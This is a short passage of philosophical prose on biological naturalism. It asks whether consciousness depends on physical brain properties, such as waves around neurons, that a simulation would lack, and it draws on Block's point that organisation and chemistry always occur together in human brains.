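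Biological naturalists therefore name properties that a simulation lacks. Neuroscientists can measure most of these properties, but showing that consciousness depends on any of them is much harder. Suppose researchers could stop the waves around a person's neurons while making every neuron fire as before. She would say she felt the same, because her neurons control her speech. If stopping the waves changed which neurons fired, she might report that something was wrong. But a program that calculated the waves could reproduce their effect on the neurons, and the report would then be normal again, whether or not any experience accompanied it.

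Researchers might still find that the waves disappear whenever people lose consciousness and return when they wake up, even if most other brain activity continues. This would be good evidence that the waves matter in humans. But as Block points out, the organisation and the chemistry that carries it always occur together in humans, so evidence from human brains alone may not show which of them consciousness requires.
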